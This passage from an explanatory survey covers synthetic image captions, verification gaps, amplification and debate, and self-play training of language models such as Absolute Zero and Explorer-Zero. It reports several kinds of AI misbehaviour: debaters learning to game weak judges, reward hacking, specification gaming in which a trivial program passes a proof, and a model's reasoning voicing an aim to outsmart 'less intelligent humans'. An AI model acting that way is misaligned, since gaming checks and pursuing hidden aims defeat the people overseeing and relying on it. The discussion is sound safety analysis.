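Aubin and colleagues tested whether an image model comes to depend on the habits of a single captioner. They used four captioners to caption the ImageNet dataset, then trained one image model on each set of captions and a fifth on an equal mix of all four. The test prompts were also an equal mix of the four.

Their two measures rank the models differently. The fifth model had the best LongCLIP score, meaning its images matched the prompts most closely, but the worst FID, at 8.0. The model trained only on ShareGPT4V captions, which are long, had by far the best FID, at 5.2, and the other three were between 7.3 and 7.5.

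Aubin and colleagues interpret this as a reason to use several captioners. They argue that verbose captions speed up training, but that a model trained on only one captioner's text copes less well with other kinds of prompt. The LongCLIP result supports this, though the test favoured the mixed model, the only one trained on all four styles in the test. None of the prompts came from users, so the experiment shows that the model adapts to four captioners but not how well it adapts to people. Aubin and colleagues started training their own final model with the two most verbose captioners and added the others later.

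Image and video recognition models provide clearer evidence that a captioner's habits can do harm. Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Xray-Visual Models*, trained Meta's models partly on synthetic captions. Compared with users' own captions, the synthetic ones made the models better at finding the video that matches a text but worse at classifying videos. The team suspected repetitive phrasing, which it found in about 3% of the video captions, and had a language model rewrite them in more varied words. Betker and colleagues kept some human-written text to guard against this sort of problem.

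Writing several captions for each picture is another way to add variety. With five captions per picture instead of one, Zeng and colleagues' model improved from 50.8 to 51.9 on PRISM, a test of prompt following and visual quality, but scored slightly lower on another test. The benefit was larger with fewer training pictures.

### When to keep the web text

Other developers have used different shares of synthetic captions from OpenAI's 95%. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes training with a 50% chance of using alt text and a 50% chance of using one of five synthetic captions, which improved how well images matched their prompts. Zeng and colleagues used no alt text, yet their model i1 beat the best earlier model with open data, code and weights by an average of 29.5 points on five tests. A model evidently doesn't need the last 5% of original text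 to score well, though such tests contain few of the rare names that alt text supplies.

*Nucleus-Image* replaces the fixed share with a decision for each picture. A CLIP-based score s measures how well the web text matches the picture, and a simple rule determines what happens to the text:

- If s is above 0.65, the web text stays in the dataset as a caption.
- If s is between 0.30 and 0.65, a captioner receives both the picture and the web text and writes an improved version.
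- If s is below 0.30, a captioner writes a new caption without using the web text.

The developers set these thresholds using a human-labelled sample. In the middle range, the dataset also keeps the original text as a separate caption. Diagrams, scientific figures and other pictures on which captioners often invent details go to more precise models.

The rule is more sensible than a fixed share, since a good web caption and an advertisement for bedroom furniture shouldn't have the same chance of being used. Its weakness is that it relies on CLIP scores. If CLIP has never learned the name of a small bridge, it may give a correct caption a low score, and the rule will then discard a name worth keeping. A fluent caption with one wrong detail may pass, because CLIP scores are poor at detecting subtle errors.

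### Which of the 2023 claims have held up

The main claim, that image models follow prompts better when they train on detailed synthetic captions, has held up well. The strongest support comes from the human raters in Segalis and colleagues' study, and most image generators since DALL-E 3 have used such captions. But there are other ways to get a similar gain. *MIRO* (2025) describes an image model trained on pictures along with quality scores from several reward models, which takes much less compute than recaptioning. Without synthetic captions, it did about as well on GenEval as a baseline trained with them. Combining the two methods gave a score of 68 out of 100, compared with 57 for synthetic captions alone.

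Synthetic captions have downsides, despite claims to the contrary. Training on long captions can make a model much worse at short prompts, and the model also picks up the captioner's errors and verbal habits. OpenAI had already noticed most of this in 2023, and its remedy, rewriting prompts, still works.

The best share of synthetic captions is still unknown. OpenAI found that a higher share worked better, but it tested one captioner on one dataset and scored the results with CLIP. Good models have since used synthetic captions for anywhere from half to all of their training images. The best share probably depends on how accurate the captioner is and how much useful information the original text contains, and both vary from picture to picture.

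## Where the improvement comes from

AlphaGo Zero learned to beat every earlier Go program by training on games it had played against itself, and OpenAI's captioner wrote fuller descriptions than most of the web text it had learned from. Both results seem to conflict with the common-sense view that training on a model's output should at best pass on information the model already had. This view has an exact form in information theory, and it is partly right.

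### The information objection

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose someone produces Z from Y alone, with no other access to X. The data-processing inequality is then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

A model trained on another model's output can't get more information about the world from that output than the other model had. Similarly, a description of a room by someone who has seen only a photograph of it can't reveal more about the room than the photograph does. If a lamp stood outside the frame, the writer can only guess that it was there.

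In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use AlphaZero's self-play to argue that the classical measures of information miss something important about learning. One of these measures, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A short program containing the game's rules, the training algorithm and the starting random numbers could in principle reproduce AlphaZero's weights, so by this measure the large finished network contains very little information.

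### What computation adds

Information in the classical sense does not account for the time it takes to compute an answer. For example, the only way to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers is 83 × 97. Printing the two factors next to the number adds no classical information, because anyone with enough time could work them out, but it greatly helps someone who has only ten seconds. Similarly, the rules of Go determine who would win from any position with perfect play, but no player has the time to work it out.

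*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. They contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans by the classical measure, even if nobody can read them. Decoding them adds nothing by that measure, yet it can "create usable information". The paper concludes that this invalidates the data-processing inequality, whereas *Data Checklist* (2024) says that making existing information easier to use doesn't violate it. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the inequality always holds for classical information but can fail for measures that count only what a learner with limited computation can extract.

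Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of this second kind. For a given time limit, they consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, and choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that much time can extract. The bits in the second term look random to that learner. A long series of coin flips has almost no epiplexity because it has no pattern to learn, and an endlessly repeated "01" has almost none because its pattern is trivial.

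This lets us say that AlphaZero learned a great deal from simple rules, but the theory does not yet explain AlphaZero. Finzi and colleagues prove that data with growing epiplexity exists, but the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic in the size of the data, which they call very modest. Epiplexity also measures how much structure a model can learn, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. For example, Samuel's checkers program would still have learned a lot of structure if he had reversed the sign and trained it to lose.

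### What an outside check adds

Computation has to be steered, and a check from outside the model can do this. Some checks also add information in the classical sense, because the verdict depends on something the model had no access to, such as a laboratory measurement or a person's opinion. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a reliable verdict provides about 0.88 bits of information. That is much less than a worked solution, but a training loop can collect millions of verdicts.

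The rules of Go fit on a page, so they add little classical information, but they are valuable because a program can apply them to any number of new games and always determine the correct winner. A training loop that uses these rules can still be called self-improvement, even though the model doesn't do everything alone. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes verifiers and teacher models in its definition, as long as the loop runs without continuous human supervision.

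The objection still holds for facts that are absent from the model, its data and the check. AlphaGo Zero, for example, could not have learned the European champion's name from self-play, no matter how many games it played.

### The two cases compared

| | AlphaGo Zero | DALL-E 3's captions |
|---|---|---|
| Source of better examples | Search from each position | A captioner that combines what it learned from many noisy captions |
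| Main human contribution | Rules, network design and search method | Pictures, web text and the choice of what a caption should mention |
| Check on the results | The rules determine each winner | None reported |
| Repetition | Each new network improves the next search | One pass over a fixed set of pictures |
| Main limit | Situations that self-play rarely reaches | What the captioner can recognise in a picture |

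Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator", a procedure that takes a policy and returns a stronger one, which the program can then feed back in. The network remains weaker than the search it is currently trained on, but it only has to improve on the previous network for the next search to be stronger. Over repeated rounds, the network can eventually become stronger than the earlier searches it was trained on.

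The caption pipeline has no such loop, because the image generator doesn't write captions. A second pass with the same captioner would only produce more text of the same quality.

The captioner improves on its training data mainly through averaging, and Betker and colleagues describe recaptioning as "an averaging operation". One web caption for a photograph of a bathtub advertises a shop, another is a joke, and a third gives the model number of the taps. The word "bathtub" recurs across thousands of these captions, while the advertisements and jokes vary. A captioner trained to predict all of them will give the recurring word a high probability, so its captions can be more accurate than most of the captions it learned from.

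Averaging removes only errors that differ from one caption to the next. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the same point about supervised learning in general, saying that it cannot go beyond its training data "except by removing unsystematic errors". Web captions systematically leave out background objects, so averaging preserves the omission. OpenAI needed the small fine-tuning sets to correct it.

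By the data-processing inequality, a synthetic caption can't contain more information about its picture than the captioner received. DALL-E 3 could still learn things the captioner hadn't, because its image generator also trained on the pictures themselves and on some of the original captions.

### The generation-verification gap

With language models, a common way to use a check is to generate many answers, keep those that a verifier accepts and train on them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much the verifier contributes. If J is the average quality of a set of answers, the generation-verification gap between a generator f and a verifier g is

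gap(f, g) = J(answers from f after filtering by g) − J(answers from f)

When every answer is either right or wrong, J is the share that is right. The same model can both generate and check the answers, in which case the gap measures how much it could gain from checking its own work. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement, because a generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one percentage point.

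Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time and writes 100 answers.

| Filter | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of right and 10% of wrong answers | 27 | 7 | 79% | 49 points |
| Passes 60% of right and 40% of wrong answers | 18 | 28 | 39% | 9 points |
| Passes 50% of both | 15 | 35 | 30% | 0 |

A filter multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of its pass rate for right answers to its pass rate for wrong ones. The odds start at 3 to 7. The first filter multiplies them by 9, giving 27 to 7, while the second multiplies them by only 1.5. Six filters like the second, applied in a row, would improve the odds slightly more than the first if their errors were independent, but they would keep only about 5% of the right answers.

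Real verifiers often add much less. When the largest Qwen-2 model checked its own answers, three checking methods gave gaps between 2.1 and 2.5 points. Requiring an answer to pass all three gave a gap of 3.65 points, well below their sum, as expected if their mistakes partly overlapped. When Song and colleagues also varied the generator and the verifier separately, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because a strong generator's mistakes are harder to spot.

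A model may also be unable to check a task that is easy to check in principle. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in. On 4 by 4 puzzles, the Qwen-2 model with 72 billion weights was right 8.8% of the time, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 points. The version with 7 billion weights was right 2.1% of the time, and filtering added nothing.

On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point for every Qwen-2 model they tested. They had expected this, since a model that has never learned a fact has little basis for checking it. But in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models learn to verify facts before they can produce them. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could tell whether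 a proposed cure was correct while they could still only rarely name the correct one themselves.

The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, while Song and colleagues filtered answers that the model had generated. If the generator never produces the right answer, even an accurate filter has no right answer to keep. Variety in the generator's answers therefore matters as much as the filter's accuracy.

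### When the filter shares the generator's mistakes

The calculation above treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose instead that 20 of the 70 wrong answers are slips and the other 50 come from one systematic error that the verifier also makes. The verifier passes 90% of the right answers, 10% of the slips and 90% of the systematic errors. It then keeps 27 right answers, 2 slips and 45 systematic errors, so only 36% of the filtered set is right.

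The next table shows what happens if a student reproduces the filtered set exactly, becomes the new generator and faces the same filter again.

| | Right, filter with separate mistakes | Right, filter with a shared mistake | Answers with the shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| After one round | 79% | 36% | 61% |
| After two rounds | 97% | 37% | 62% |

With the shared mistake, accuracy can never rise above 37.5%, because the filter removes the slips but doesn't change the ratio of right answers to misunderstandings. Testing the filter on slips alone would not reveal the problem, because it handles them as well as the first filter does. If the verifier passed only 60% of the right answers, perhaps because the others looked unfamiliar, accuracy would fall to 28% after one round.

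A majority vote among the model's own answers doesn't help here, since the misunderstanding gets 50 votes and the right answer at most 30. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues followed a self-training loop that treated the most frequent answer as correct. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked in the fourth of 15 rounds and later declined. The loop also trained a model to write the questions, so shared mistakes may not be the only cause of the decline.

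Song and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they repeated their own procedure. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for both small and large models. A single attempt at a question became more likely to succeed, but the chance of at least one success in many attempts fell. They suspect that the verifier rejected correct but rare answers.

The rules of Go determine who won a finished AlphaGo Zero self-play game, whatever the network predicted, so the network's mistakes can't make the recorded result wrong. Correct scoring didn't prevent KataGo's weakness against ring attacks, because its self-play rarely generated the games that would have exposed it.

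### Amplification and distillation

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, thought AlphaGo Zero followed a pattern that might work outside games, which he described as a loop of two steps. Amplification uses a model many times to reach a better decision than it could in one run, and distillation trains the model to make that better decision directly. In AlphaGo Zero, the search amplifies the network and training distils the result. Anthony and colleagues compare the same two steps to how a person builds intuition by studying worked problems and then uses it to guide a longer analysis.

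The search needs a definition of winning, which most questions people care about don't have. Christiano asked whether another kind of amplification could make a model more capable while preserving its original aims. For example, the model might imitate a person, and amplification might let that imitation think for longer or divide a problem among many copies of itself.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned this into a training method called Iterated Amplification. A person breaks a question into smaller ones, passes those to copies of the model and combines the replies. The model then trains to predict the combined answer. At first its replies are useless, so it learns only from questions that the person can answer unaided. Once it can answer those, the person can use its help with slightly harder ones. To save the person's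 time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies, and it produces most of the training data.

The researchers tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In one task, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the model must find where an item ends up after as many as 64 shuffles. If the model can track an item through four shuffles, the algorithm can track it through eight by using the model twice, starting the second time from the position the model gave the first time.

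The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is good evidence that such a loop can teach a model new answers without an outside check on each one. But the algorithm always split the questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

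### Can the loop preserve human aims?

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the comparison with AlphaGo leaves out the precise definition of victory, external to the network, that keeps AlphaGo's search directed at winning. He imagines a Go network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs, and a second network that learns to reach the first one's later conclusions immediately. Repeating this won't keep improving play if running the original network longer stops helping at some point, because nothing outside the network can show that it has gone wrong.

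Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than a person thinking for an arbitrarily long time. He doesn't consider this a serious limit, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually. That may be true of someone who thinks for years, but amplification gets its data from short periods of human work, so its success depends heavily on how well many short contributions combine.

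Yudkowsky doubts that combining them would be safe. He pictures a large organisation whose members each work for one day, pass notes to one another and never see the whole plan. Together they might design something that none of them understands, and their good intentions would then have no influence on what it does. Christiano replies that systems acquire bad aims through particular kinds of optimisation, not by accident. He wants to start with weak agents that don't do this kind of optimisation and combine them in ways that don't introduce it. He accepts that this might be impossible and suggests testing it on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

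A separate problem with distillation is that the student is never an exact copy. Yudkowsky thinks that a perfect imitation of a person would share that person's values, but that an imitation which only looks right to human observers could have harmful properties they can't detect. Perfect imitation may also require a system more capable than the person, just as imitating a great Go player's every move is harder than beating him. Christiano doesn't expect perfect imitation either. He would rely on a more capable, amplified system to inspect each new student, and on separate methods to find situations where the student might behave badly. He regards both as hard unsolved problems.

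The copying problem seems the most important, because it is the clearest difference from Go. AlphaGo Zero's network is also an imperfect copy of its search, but the next search and the results of finished games can correct its errors. A loop without a rule to decide the outcome must rely on the system that inspects its output, which comes from the same loop and may have inherited the same errors.

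### Debate as self-play

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a training method that again relies on an outside judge. Two copies of a model answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and each copy is trained to win. The researchers describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two strong programs play on from it and count the score at the end.

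Debate depends on the claim in "AI safety via debate" that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks her how many are below 500 and how many are above. At least one of her two figures must be wrong, so Bob picks that one and asks her to split that range again. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can easily test, so the judge can catch the false total without counting the primes.

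Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge who can only check a proposed answer quickly can settle the problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle all of PSPACE, which includes NP and perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Real debaters have limited computing power, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives debate rules under which the side arguing for the right answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. This gives a theoretical reason to train debaters by self-play.

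In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When two agents with competing answers chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the agents could reveal only real pixels, whereas a debater using words can invent evidence.

A human judge is a less reliable check than the rules of Go. Irving and colleagues worry that people may favour what they already believe, which would make them like the filter with a shared mistake. They also describe how training might cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest, they forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lying starts to win again. A pool of earlier opponents, like the one in the original AlphaGo, can sometimes prevent this. The KataGo case suggests a further problem, since two copies of one model may overlook the same decisive argument.

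Experiments with language models have given mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses code and logic problems whose answers a program can verify to compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case to the judge. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of accepting them. More rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, and one independent critique gave most of the benefit. This fits the filter arithmetic, since a critic helps only by catching mistakes that the judge would otherwise miss.

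When debate supplies the training signal, the debaters also have an incentive to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work in which training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to game the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) likewise uses a weaker judge, which stays fixed during training. Compared with ordinary training on another model's feedback, debate reduced but did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

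## Self-play for language models

AlphaGo Zero always played an opponent of its own strength, and each game ended with a winner determined by the rules of Go. A language model writing an essay or answering a question has no opponent and no final position to score, and people may disagree about which of two answers is better. To use self-play on language models, researchers need a source of suitably difficult tasks and a way to decide whether the model has completed them. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found that studies cluster in areas such as code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

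### Learning from checkable answers

The simplest approach keeps questions from humans and automates only the grading. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned largely from questions whose final answers a program could mark right or wrong. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and it earns a reward if the answer is right, regardless of the reasoning. For a variant called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied this training directly to a model that had only learned to predict text, with no worked solutions to imitate. R1 first imitated some worked solutions, so the two differ much as AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero did. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, describe R1 as the first model with downloadable weights to match or surpass o1, OpenAI's reasoning model.

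DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

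The difficulty of the questions therefore matters a great deal. A group of eight is useless in fewer than 1% of cases when the model answers the question correctly half the time, but in about 92% of cases when it answers correctly 1% of the time. As the model improves, more of the questions in a fixed collection become too easy to teach it anything, whereas AlphaGo Zero's opponent improved as AlphaGo Zero did.

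### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, applied AlphaZero's method to mathematical proofs. It wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People had written too few problems in Lean to train on, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose. A second network then searched for proofs or disproofs of the translated statements, Lean checked them, and the network learned from those that passed.

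This combines the two precedents. The translator, much like DALL-E 3's captioner, rewrote human material in a form another model could learn from. The prover, like AlphaZero, improved through search and a check that its own mistakes couldn't affect.

The combination also makes errors in the rewritten data less harmful. A wrong caption teaches an image generator something false about a picture, but a mistranslated problem is usually still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove, and Lean still checks the proof correctly. The mistake matters only when someone wants the answer to the original problem, which is why people translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal.

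### Absolute Zero

AlphaProof's problems still came from people. In Absolute Zero, a single language model sets its own problems as the proposer and answers them as the solver. Each task involves a short Python program, an input, and the output the program produces from that input.

| Task | What the solver receives | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A program and an input | The output |
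| Abduction | A program and an output | An input that gives this output |
| Induction | Half of a set of inputs and outputs, with a short description | A program that also works for the other half |

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The proposer therefore doesn't need to produce the answer to its own question. For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description.

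The system runs each program in Python and rejects any that crash, return nothing or use certain risky packages. It also runs each program twice and rejects those whose outputs differ, since a program that behaves randomly has no single right answer. To encourage variety, the proposer is given several earlier tasks and told to write something different. Zhao and colleagues started the collection with one program, which returns its input unchanged.

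The solver's reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1
r_propose = 1 − r̄ otherwise

In training, a wrong but properly formatted response gets −0.5 instead of 0, and a badly formatted one gets −1.

Zhao and colleagues write that this formula rewards moderately difficult tasks the most. Taken literally, it gives the highest reward to the hardest task that the solver manages at least once. In eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875 and four successes earn it 0.5. But very hard tasks usually produce no success at all, and then the proposer gets nothing. If the solver's true success rate is p and it makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

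(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

For eight attempts, this is highest when p is about 26%, so the formula favours moderately difficult tasks on average. With more attempts, it would favour harder ones.

### A worked task

In one task that the model set itself, a program takes a list of numbers and a target. It computes running totals of the list, looks for two that differ by the target, and returns the earlier one. The solver had to find an input that would make the program return 1.

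The solver first tried the list [1, 2] with a target of 1. The running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2, so the program returns nothing. After several more failures, the solver tried [2, −1, 1] with the same target. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The third total is 1 more than the second, so the program returns the second total, 1. The answer counted as correct even though the proposer had used a different input.

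If 2 of 8 attempts at this task succeed, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. The two successful attempts receive 1 each, and the other six receive −0.5 each if they are correctly formatted. Training then updates the weights that both roles share.

### What Absolute Zero achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on standard programming and maths problems, which differ from the tasks used in training. The average score of a Qwen coding model with 7 billion weights rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model trained without worked solutions scored 48.6 after learning from 57,000 problems collected by people.

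That comparison somewhat favors Absolute Zero, because the earlier model started from the general version of Qwen instead of the code version. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it scored only 46.8. That was still higher than three other models that started from the code version and trained on 22,000 to 484,000 human-collected examples, which scored between 41.5 and 44.3. Tasks the model invented were therefore at least competitive with human ones.

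More surprisingly, the code model's average on the maths tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, though it had practised only on programs. It more likely got better at working through problems step by step, and so at using the mathematics it had already learned, than picked up much new mathematics from the programs. Zhao and colleagues found that its responses grew longer during training, especially on abduction tasks, where it learned to test one input after another.

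Larger models gained more. The averages rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

Training the proposer mattered less than one might expect. The general model's score fell from 46.8 to 45.4 when the researchers trained only the solver, to 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw earlier tasks, and to 43.3 when the model practised only deduction. The variety of tasks seems to have contributed more than the reward for difficulty.

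"Zero data" is accurate only for this stage of training. Qwen had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, and people chose Python, the three kinds of task and the reward formulas.

Zhao and colleagues also found worrying passages in the reasoning of a version based on Meta's Llama model. In one, the model wrote of an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A stray sentence from a small model is weak evidence that it has such a goal, but nothing in the training would have discouraged such passages, because Python checked only the answers.

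### Formal proof as the check

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank checks by strength, from formal proof down to a model's assessment of its own work. They observe that systems with stronger checks have improved more.

Absolute Zero's check for induction tasks doesn't prove that a program is correct, since a program can work on every example and still be wrong. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) requires a proof. Its proposer writes a specification, a mathematical statement of which inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program in the language Rust together with a proof, and a tool called Verus checks that the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

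The proof guarantees only what is in the specification. If a specification requires a sorted list but not that the list contain the original numbers, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

Wilf and colleagues used a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and started with 274 problems derived from human-written ones. In each round, the solver attempted every problem ten times, and the researchers retrained the original model on one verified solution to each solved problem. They gave the proposer 12 problems, labelled from easy to impossible according to the solver's success, and it wrote new ones at a requested difficulty. Verus accepts only correct programs but sometimes rejects correct ones, so the researchers never penalised the solver for a rejected program.

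The solver succeeded on 25.3% of single attempts at 78 problems outside the training set, compared with 11.0% for a model trained only on the starting problems. When Wilf and colleagues skipped the check and trained on every solution, the rate fell to 11.3%, so the newly invented problems barely helped without the check.

Other parts of the design mattered less. The full system averaged 43.3 across all the tests. The average fell to 40.9 without the difficulty labels, to 38.7 when the proposer had a fixed set of examples, and to 27.9 without the check. The labels gave only loose control over difficulty, since the solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at supposedly easy problems and 36% of attempts at supposedly hard ones.

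Repeating the loop also helped. Wilf and colleagues compared writing 1,000 new problems at once with writing 200 in each of five rounds. The success rate on the starting problems was 21.0% with one round and 42.3% with five, probably because later problems could build on what the solver had already learned.

### Program execution as the check

Many useful tasks involve a series of actions instead of one answer. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write games as Python programs, which keep track of the situation, respond to each move and award points. The same model then learned by playing the games. In one of the paper's examples, the player has six tries to guess a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right.

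Running the program gives a definite score, but the model wrote the scoring rule, so the check is weaker than in Absolute Zero, where people decided what counts as success. The researchers confirm that each game runs, but this doesn't show that the game rewards anything worth learning.

To identify useful games, the designer also writes a hint for each one. Its reward is based on the difference between the player's average score with the hint, r̄(e|h), and without it, r̄(e):

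r_D(e) = r̄(e|h) − r̄(e)

A large difference means the game can be won but is still too hard for the player alone. If the player wins with or without help, it has nothing left to learn from the game, and if it loses even with help, the game may be impossible to win.

The average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model trained, rose from 50.2 to 58.3 on eight tests. The same model trained on 400 hand-engineered environments reached 53.0. The average gain was about 13 points on the four tests of automatically generated puzzles and about 3 on competition maths, science and programming. In a second version, the model designed simulated tools and tasks for using them, and its score on a test of multi-step tool use rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

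### Majority vote as the check

Some systems have no outside check and treat the solver's most common answer as correct. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a small Qwen model only a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. The proposer writes a question and the solver answers it several times. The solver earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the majority and 0 for each of the others. The proposer earns 1 unless all the answers agree or all of them differ.

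The questions became harder as training went on. At the start, the model generated 563 + 247 − 189 for itself to solve. After 20 steps, it generated 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. Its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations.

Part of this improvement had little to do with the vote. A control run that rewarded only the format of the answer reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on equations, so most of the improvement on equations may have come from better formatting rather than better algebra.

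R-Zero (2025) trains two copies of a model, one to ask questions and one to answer them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe its reward for questions, in which s is the share of answers that agree with the majority:

R = min(s, 1 − s)

The reward is highest when exactly half of the answers agree, but a close vote is also less trustworthy. Suppose ten attempts give the answer 12 five times, 15 three times and 20 twice. The question earns the maximum reward of 0.5. If the right answer is 15, training pushes the solver away from its three correct answers and towards the five answers of 12.

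R-Zero nevertheless did well at first. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, it raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen model's average on seven maths tests from 42.6 to 49.1, while Absolute Zero, with its much stronger check, raised it to 46.4. R-Zero practised mathematics directly, whereas Absolute Zero practised only code, which would explain why the result seems to contradict the pattern that Chen, Wang and Qu observed. For a few rounds, a weak check on relevant problems can evidently help more than a strong check on less relevant ones.

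### Longer tasks

A majority vote works much less well when a task takes many steps. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026) trained models to act in simulated worlds, including a household described in text and a set of phone-style apps. A proposer often can't tell what is possible when it first views such a world, so Explorer-Zero's proposer explores and carries out a task itself before writing the final instruction for the solver. The program saves the state of the world at the end and at useful points along the way.

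The solver gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the same final state. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of the saved intermediate states it reached. If the task is to wash an apple and put it in the fridge, and the proposer marked both steps, a solver that only washes the apple gets 0.5. Failed attempts can then receive different rewards, so GRPO can learn from them even when no attempt finishes the task.

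| Training of the solver | Household | Science experiments | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero's majority vote | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

The figures for apps come from a model with 30 billion weights and the others from one with 4 billion. Human tasks still worked best when only one source of training was used, but self-play before training on them improved the results in all three worlds.

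Removing the intermediate rewards cut the success rate in the app world from 59.7% to 45.8%. The proposer also stopped marking steps in that version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the solver's reward. The intermediate steps helped mainly on complicated tasks.

Comparing states shows whether the solver did what the proposer did, but not whether the instruction described it well. A vague instruction could make a sensible solver fail. People also contributed a lot by building the simulated worlds, including five months spent generating data for the app world.

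### Choosing the difficulty

The systems reward different levels of task difficulty. The next table shows the proposer's difficulty reward for each number of successful attempts out of eight. For Self-Questioning Language Models and R-Zero, an attempt counts as successful if its answer matches the majority answer.

| Successful attempts | Absolute Zero | Self-Questioning Language Models | R-Zero | Explorer-Zero |
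|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

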